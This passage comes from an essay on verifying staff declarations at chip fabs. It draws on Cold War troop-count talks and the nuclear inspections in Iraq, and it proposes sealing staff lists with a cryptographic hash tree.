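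Governments also had less to gain from an exact count of soldiers. They could discharge a trained soldier one year and call him up again the next, but they could not bring back a scrapped tank. American analysts were confident of detecting a build-up large enough to threaten NATO and could tolerate some uncertainty about smaller ones. If "several tens of thousands" means 20,000 to 50,000, the excess they might miss was about 2 to 5 percent of the Pact's ground troops. The smaller scheme at the example fab diverts 40 people, which is also 2 percent. Having 2 percent more conscripts would hardly have changed the military balance in Europe, but 40 experienced process engineers could help a hidden fab considerably.

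The last obstacle, reciprocity, would be just as serious for chips. Washington did not expect the Soviets to accept a full count of their troops and did not want Soviet inspectors counting NATO's. Under a chip agreement, the United States would have to let Chinese inspectors, or an international team that included them, check the staff of TSMC's plants in Arizona. Companies would object that a list of every employee's job and shift would show a competitor how they run a fab, much as the East objected to giving figures for each division. A headcount at the gate would reveal far less, so the two governments would probably accept that first.

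## Named staff lists in the inspections of Iraq

The states that signed CFE-1A chose to let inspectors ask little about their soldiers, but Iraq had no such choice after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. UN Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to declare its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, and provided for inspectors to look for anything it left out. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) ran the nuclear inspections with help from a new UN body, the Special Commission (UNSCOM). Inspectors twice sought the names of people in these programmes. In 1991 they found personnel records in a Baghdad office, and in 2002 they asked Iraq to write a list.

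### Payrolls in a Baghdad office

In its first declaration, in April 1991, Iraq denied having any material that could be used in nuclear weapons. In its third, in July, it admitted to several methods of enriching uranium but not to any plan for a bomb. Records would have settled whether it had such a plan, but the programme's staff kept moving them, and inspectors found almost none at any research or production site.

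That July a defector described where officials were gathering the documents. David Kay, who led the IAEA's sixth inspection, told Frontline's *Spying on Saddam* that on an earlier mission he had jogged around the building every morning to see how closely guards watched it. In September he returned with a team of 45 to find the programme's design, procurement and personnel records, according to Davis and Kay's *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*.

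On 23 September the team found metal trunks full of technical reports. Iraqi officials took the trunks by force and returned them about six hours later. Iraq later admitted using those hours to catalogue the reports and remove the ones from its weapons group, according to FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, which draws on the agency's own reports. Dillon and Baute's *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq* says the returned trunks held about 1,300 of the project's 1,574 technical reports. Inspectors got a nearly complete set only after August 1995, when the minister in charge of the programme left the country and Iraq handed over more documents from his chicken farm.

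The next morning the team searched the headquarters of the project, which Iraq had code-named Petrochemical-3, and found its procurement and personnel records. Iraqi officials said the inspectors could leave only without the documents. The inspectors refused and spent four days in the car park, reading some pages to their headquarters by satellite phone. Iraq let them leave with the documents after the president of the Security Council threatened enforcement action, according to the United Nations' *UNSCOM* chronology. About 70,000 pages went to Vienna.

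*IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) confirms that the documents included payrolls and organisation charts, which showed a large, well-organised and well-funded programme. The programme's purpose was clear only from a progress report on weapons development, which described work on the parts of an implosion bomb.

Dillon and Baute describe the structure that the IAEA worked out from the documents, later inspections and Iraq's revised declarations. One group worked on enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion and later by centrifuge, and a second worked on enriching it with large magnets. A third handled engineering, administration and purchasing, and a fourth was to build the weapon.

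The number of staff is less certain. Davis and Kay give an estimate of 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, taken from Kay's testimony to the US Senate in October 1991, but don't say whether anyone counted them from the payrolls. FAS's *Petrochemical Project 3 (PC-3)* puts the project and Iraq's atomic energy commission together at about 7,000 people. The two figures might agree if the second leaves out builders and factory hands. The same problem of whom to count blocked the talks in Vienna.

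These payrolls were good evidence because the programme's clerks wrote them to pay people, without inspectors in mind. A state writes its staff declaration for inspectors to read, so if fab inspectors ever get the chance to compare it with a payroll file that nobody prepared for them, they should take it.

Even genuine payrolls cover only the organisation that keeps them. Iraq ran its centrifuge project at a separate site in Rashdiya, on the edge of Baghdad, under what Dillon and Baute call a deliberately ill-defined hierarchy. The project had some ties to Petrochemical-3 and others directly to the ministry. The IAEA did not establish that the centrifuge work was at Rashdiya until 1995, four years after it seized the headquarters files.

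One person's name could still link two sites. The report on the eighth inspection, in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1991), notes that the leader of the nuclear weapons research also sat on the advisory committee of a site called Al Atheer. Iraq had presented Al Atheer as a centre for materials research until that October, when it admitted that the site also served the weapons programme. Fab inspectors could likewise check whether a declared fab's managers also sit on the boards of companies with no obvious business.

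### The list that Iraq wrote in 2002

UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. Four years later, as the United States threatened to invade Iraq, the Security Council passed Resolution 1441 and sent in UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, alongside the IAEA. The resolution gave inspectors a right to the names of everyone who worked or had worked in Iraq's weapons programmes. It also let them interview anyone in private, inside Iraq or abroad. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that in mid-December 2002 Iraq had two weeks to provide a list of its weapons scientists.

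UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, told the Security Council on 27 January 2003 that Iraq had supplied some 400 names for its chemical, biological and missile programmes, and about 80 more after he raised the matter in Baghdad. UNSCOM had known of more than 3,500 people in those programmes from interviews in the 1990s, documents and other sources. So even if every name Iraq supplied was also in UNSCOM's files, about 3,000 of the people UNSCOM knew of were missing from Iraq's list.

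Blix could make this comparison only because UNSCOM had kept its own records. Without them, Iraq's list of 480 names might have looked reasonable. But the comparison could not show why the other names were missing. Iraq may have listed senior people and left out technicians, and some of the 3,500 had presumably died or emigrated, although the resolution covered former staff too.

Inspectors at first had trouble interviewing Iraqi scientists and engineers in private. Squassoni (2003) writes in *Iraq*, a report for the US Congress, that Iraqi officials sat in on these interviews during the 1990s. By late January 2003 UNMOVIC had asked 11 people to talk in private, and all insisted on having an Iraqi official present or meeting at a government office. Blix suggested that they may have wanted a witness to prove they had told the inspectors nothing forbidden.

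Squassoni writes that Iraq had reportedly discouraged private interviews but relented by mid-February. On 7 March Blix reported that 10 of the 38 people asked so far had accepted UNMOVIC's terms, seven of them in the previous week. More people were accepting, but most still would not talk alone even after their government had told them they could, and they had to go on living in Iraq after the inspectors left.

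Fab inspectors should expect the same. The only engineer who agrees to a private interview will attract attention, so it would be safer to interview everyone in a random sample, each for the same length of time, whether or not they have anything to say.

### A short list and no stockpiles

*UN Weapons Inspections in Iraq* (Cortright, Millar and colleagues, 2003) reported in January 2003 that UNMOVIC and the IAEA had made more than 350 inspections in their first two months without finding any banned weapons. By mid-March they had made about 750 inspections at 550 sites, but the United States and Britain still invaded.

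In June 2003 the CIA sent Kay back to Baghdad to lead the American search for the weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Kay Says About-Face on Iraq Was ‘No Eureka Moment’* reports that his first weekly report, on 4 July, expressed doubts about the agency's pre-war claims. When he resigned the following January, he said of the stockpiles, "I don't think they existed", according to SourceWatch's *David A. Kay*. Iraq had left thousands of known names off its list, but it had no stockpiles for those people to work on.

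Iraq obstructed inspectors in 1991, when it was hiding a nuclear weapons programme, and again in 2002, when it had no stockpiles to hide. Obstruction is therefore weak evidence of a hidden programme. Suppose, using invented rates, that a state with a hidden programme would hand over an incomplete list nine times in ten, and a secretive state without one would do so six times in ten. An inspector who starts out thinking the two equally likely should raise the probability of a hidden programme only from 50 to 60 percent after seeing an incomplete list. The omission would be strong evidence only if secretive states without a programme handed over incomplete lists much less often. A payroll for a secret weapons project is far stronger evidence, because a state without such a project is very unlikely to have one.

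Missing names were still a breach of the resolution, and inspectors could learn from them whom to ask about, but it would have been a mistake to treat the breach as proof of the weapons. Squassoni describes observers who took obstruction as proof that Iraq was hiding something and would have blamed the inspections if they found nothing, so no result could have cleared Iraq in their eyes. A fab agreement could avoid some of this by settling beforehand what resolves an unexplained name, such as meeting the person, a death certificate, or a new employer's records going back to the date of the move.

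### The danger to people on the list

Iraq's objections in 1991 concerned staff names from the start. On 24 September, the first day of the stand-off in the car park, Iraq complained that the inspection team had exceeded its mandate by photocopying the personal files of industrial and metallurgical staff, according to the catalogue summary of the United Nations' *Letter dated 24 September 1991 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (1991).

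The foreign minister, Ahmed Hussein, made much stronger accusations in the United Nations' *Carta de fecha 2 de octubre de 1991 dirigida al Secretario General* (1991). He accused Kay of demanding details of employees' private and family lives and the names of those who had written scientific reports. He also alleged that inspectors had opened briefcases, handled family photographs and medicines, and photographed the number plates of staff cars. He called this a violation of human rights and said its purpose was a campaign of terror against the staff and their families that would put their lives at risk.

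He was speaking for a government that was hiding a bomb programme, and inspectors needed to identify the people who wrote its technical reports. But his complaint about family details is harder to dismiss, because inspectors could map the programme without those details.

The worry about where the names would go had some basis. Hussein pointed out that 27 of the team's 44 members were American, and he said that UNSCOM's chairman had publicly objected to Kay giving Washington information before it reached the UN. Kay later called the inspectors' dependence on intelligence agencies a "Faustian bargain". He thought the inspectors could not have found the programme without satellite pictures and defectors, which only governments could supply. But in his view, from about 1994 the agencies increasingly used the inspections for their own purposes.

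For chip engineers, the most likely danger is that a rival company will use the list to recruit them. A list of 2,000 people with their employers, jobs and shifts would save recruiters months of work, and Chinese chip companies have gone to some trouble to hire engineers from Samsung and Taiwan without one. A foreign intelligence service could use the same list to choose whom to bribe or threaten. In a war, it would identify the few dozen people whose loss would most harm a fab.

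The engineers' own side can also threaten them. According to *Statement on the Interim Progress Report* (Kay, 2003), many Iraqis who spoke to the American search team were still reporting threats and intimidation some months after Saddam Hussein's government fell. A bill in the US Senate that year would have offered visas to scientists from the weapons programmes. Few fab technicians would need that much protection, but an engineer who reveals a hidden fab might.

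Inspectors can reduce the risk by collecting less information. They need each person's name, date of birth, employer, job, shift and photograph, but not a home address or anything about a spouse. They can also avoid holding most of the names.

### Committing to a list without handing it over

In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019), Philippe, Glaser and Felten propose that a state declare everything at the outset in sealed form and open the declaration piece by piece as inspections and negotiations proceed. Their example is North Korea, which would be reluctant to begin talks by giving its enemies a full list of its nuclear sites. A staff list raises the same difficulty, and a standard tool called a hash tree could deal with it. It uses hashes, the file fingerprints described earlier. For the example fab, the procedure could run like this:

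1. The state writes one entry for each of its 2,000 staff, numbers the entries, and adds a long random number to each.
2. It computes the hash of every entry.
3. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 1,000. It repeats this until only one hash remains, after 11 rounds.
4. It gives inspectors that final hash and the total of 2,000. They now hold no names.
5. On a visit, inspectors draw entry numbers at random, say number 1,437 among them.
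6. The state shows them entry 1,437 with its random number, and the 11 other hashes that join with it on the way up to the final one.
7. Inspectors redo the calculation. If they arrive at the final hash they already hold, the entry is the one the state sealed, and they ask to see the person.

The secret random number in each entry prevents guessing by creating far too many possibilities to try. Without it, a recruiter who got hold of the hashes could take a known lithography engineer, compute the hash for each job and shift the engineer might have, and look for a match.

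A visit that samples 30 people exposes 30 names, and four such visits expose at most 120 of the 2,000 names. To detect a diversion of 40 workers rather than 200, inspectors would have to open about 145 entries, so detecting smaller diversions means exposing more names.

The seal stops the state from changing its list to suit the draw. If entry 1,437 is an engineer at the hidden fab, the state can't replace him with someone in the building, or move him to the night shift, after inspectors ask for him. It can still refuse to open the entry or claim to have lost the random number, so the agreement should count any entry the state doesn't open as a person it failed to produce.

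Sealing the staff list also protects the state. In early October 1991 Iraq's foreign minister suggested that the inspectors had planted some of the documents they found, but an Iraqi letter later that month confirmed that the papers were valid, according to the United Nations report on the seventh inspection. Inspectors could not plant a name in a list the state had already sealed, because the final hash would no longer match.

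Inspectors can also use sealed lists starting from a person instead of a number. If they meet someone in the cleanroom, they can ask the state to open that person's entry. If the state sorted the entries by insurance number before sealing them, it can also prove that someone is not on the list by opening the two neighbouring entries that the person's number would fall between.

A sealed list can still be false. If the state includes 200 diverted workers when it seals the list, their entries will always open correctly, and only a request to see the workers can expose the lie. Entries for ghost employees will also open correctly.

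Secrecy also rules out some checks that require the full list of names. Inspectors could not match the whole declaration against the social-insurance register or look for one person filling two posts. They also would not build up files like UNSCOM's 3,500 names, which let Blix see how short Iraq's list was. As a compromise, inspectors could run those comparisons on a computer that stays at the fab, after checking that the list on it produces the final hash. They would leave with only the mismatches and the names they had sampled.
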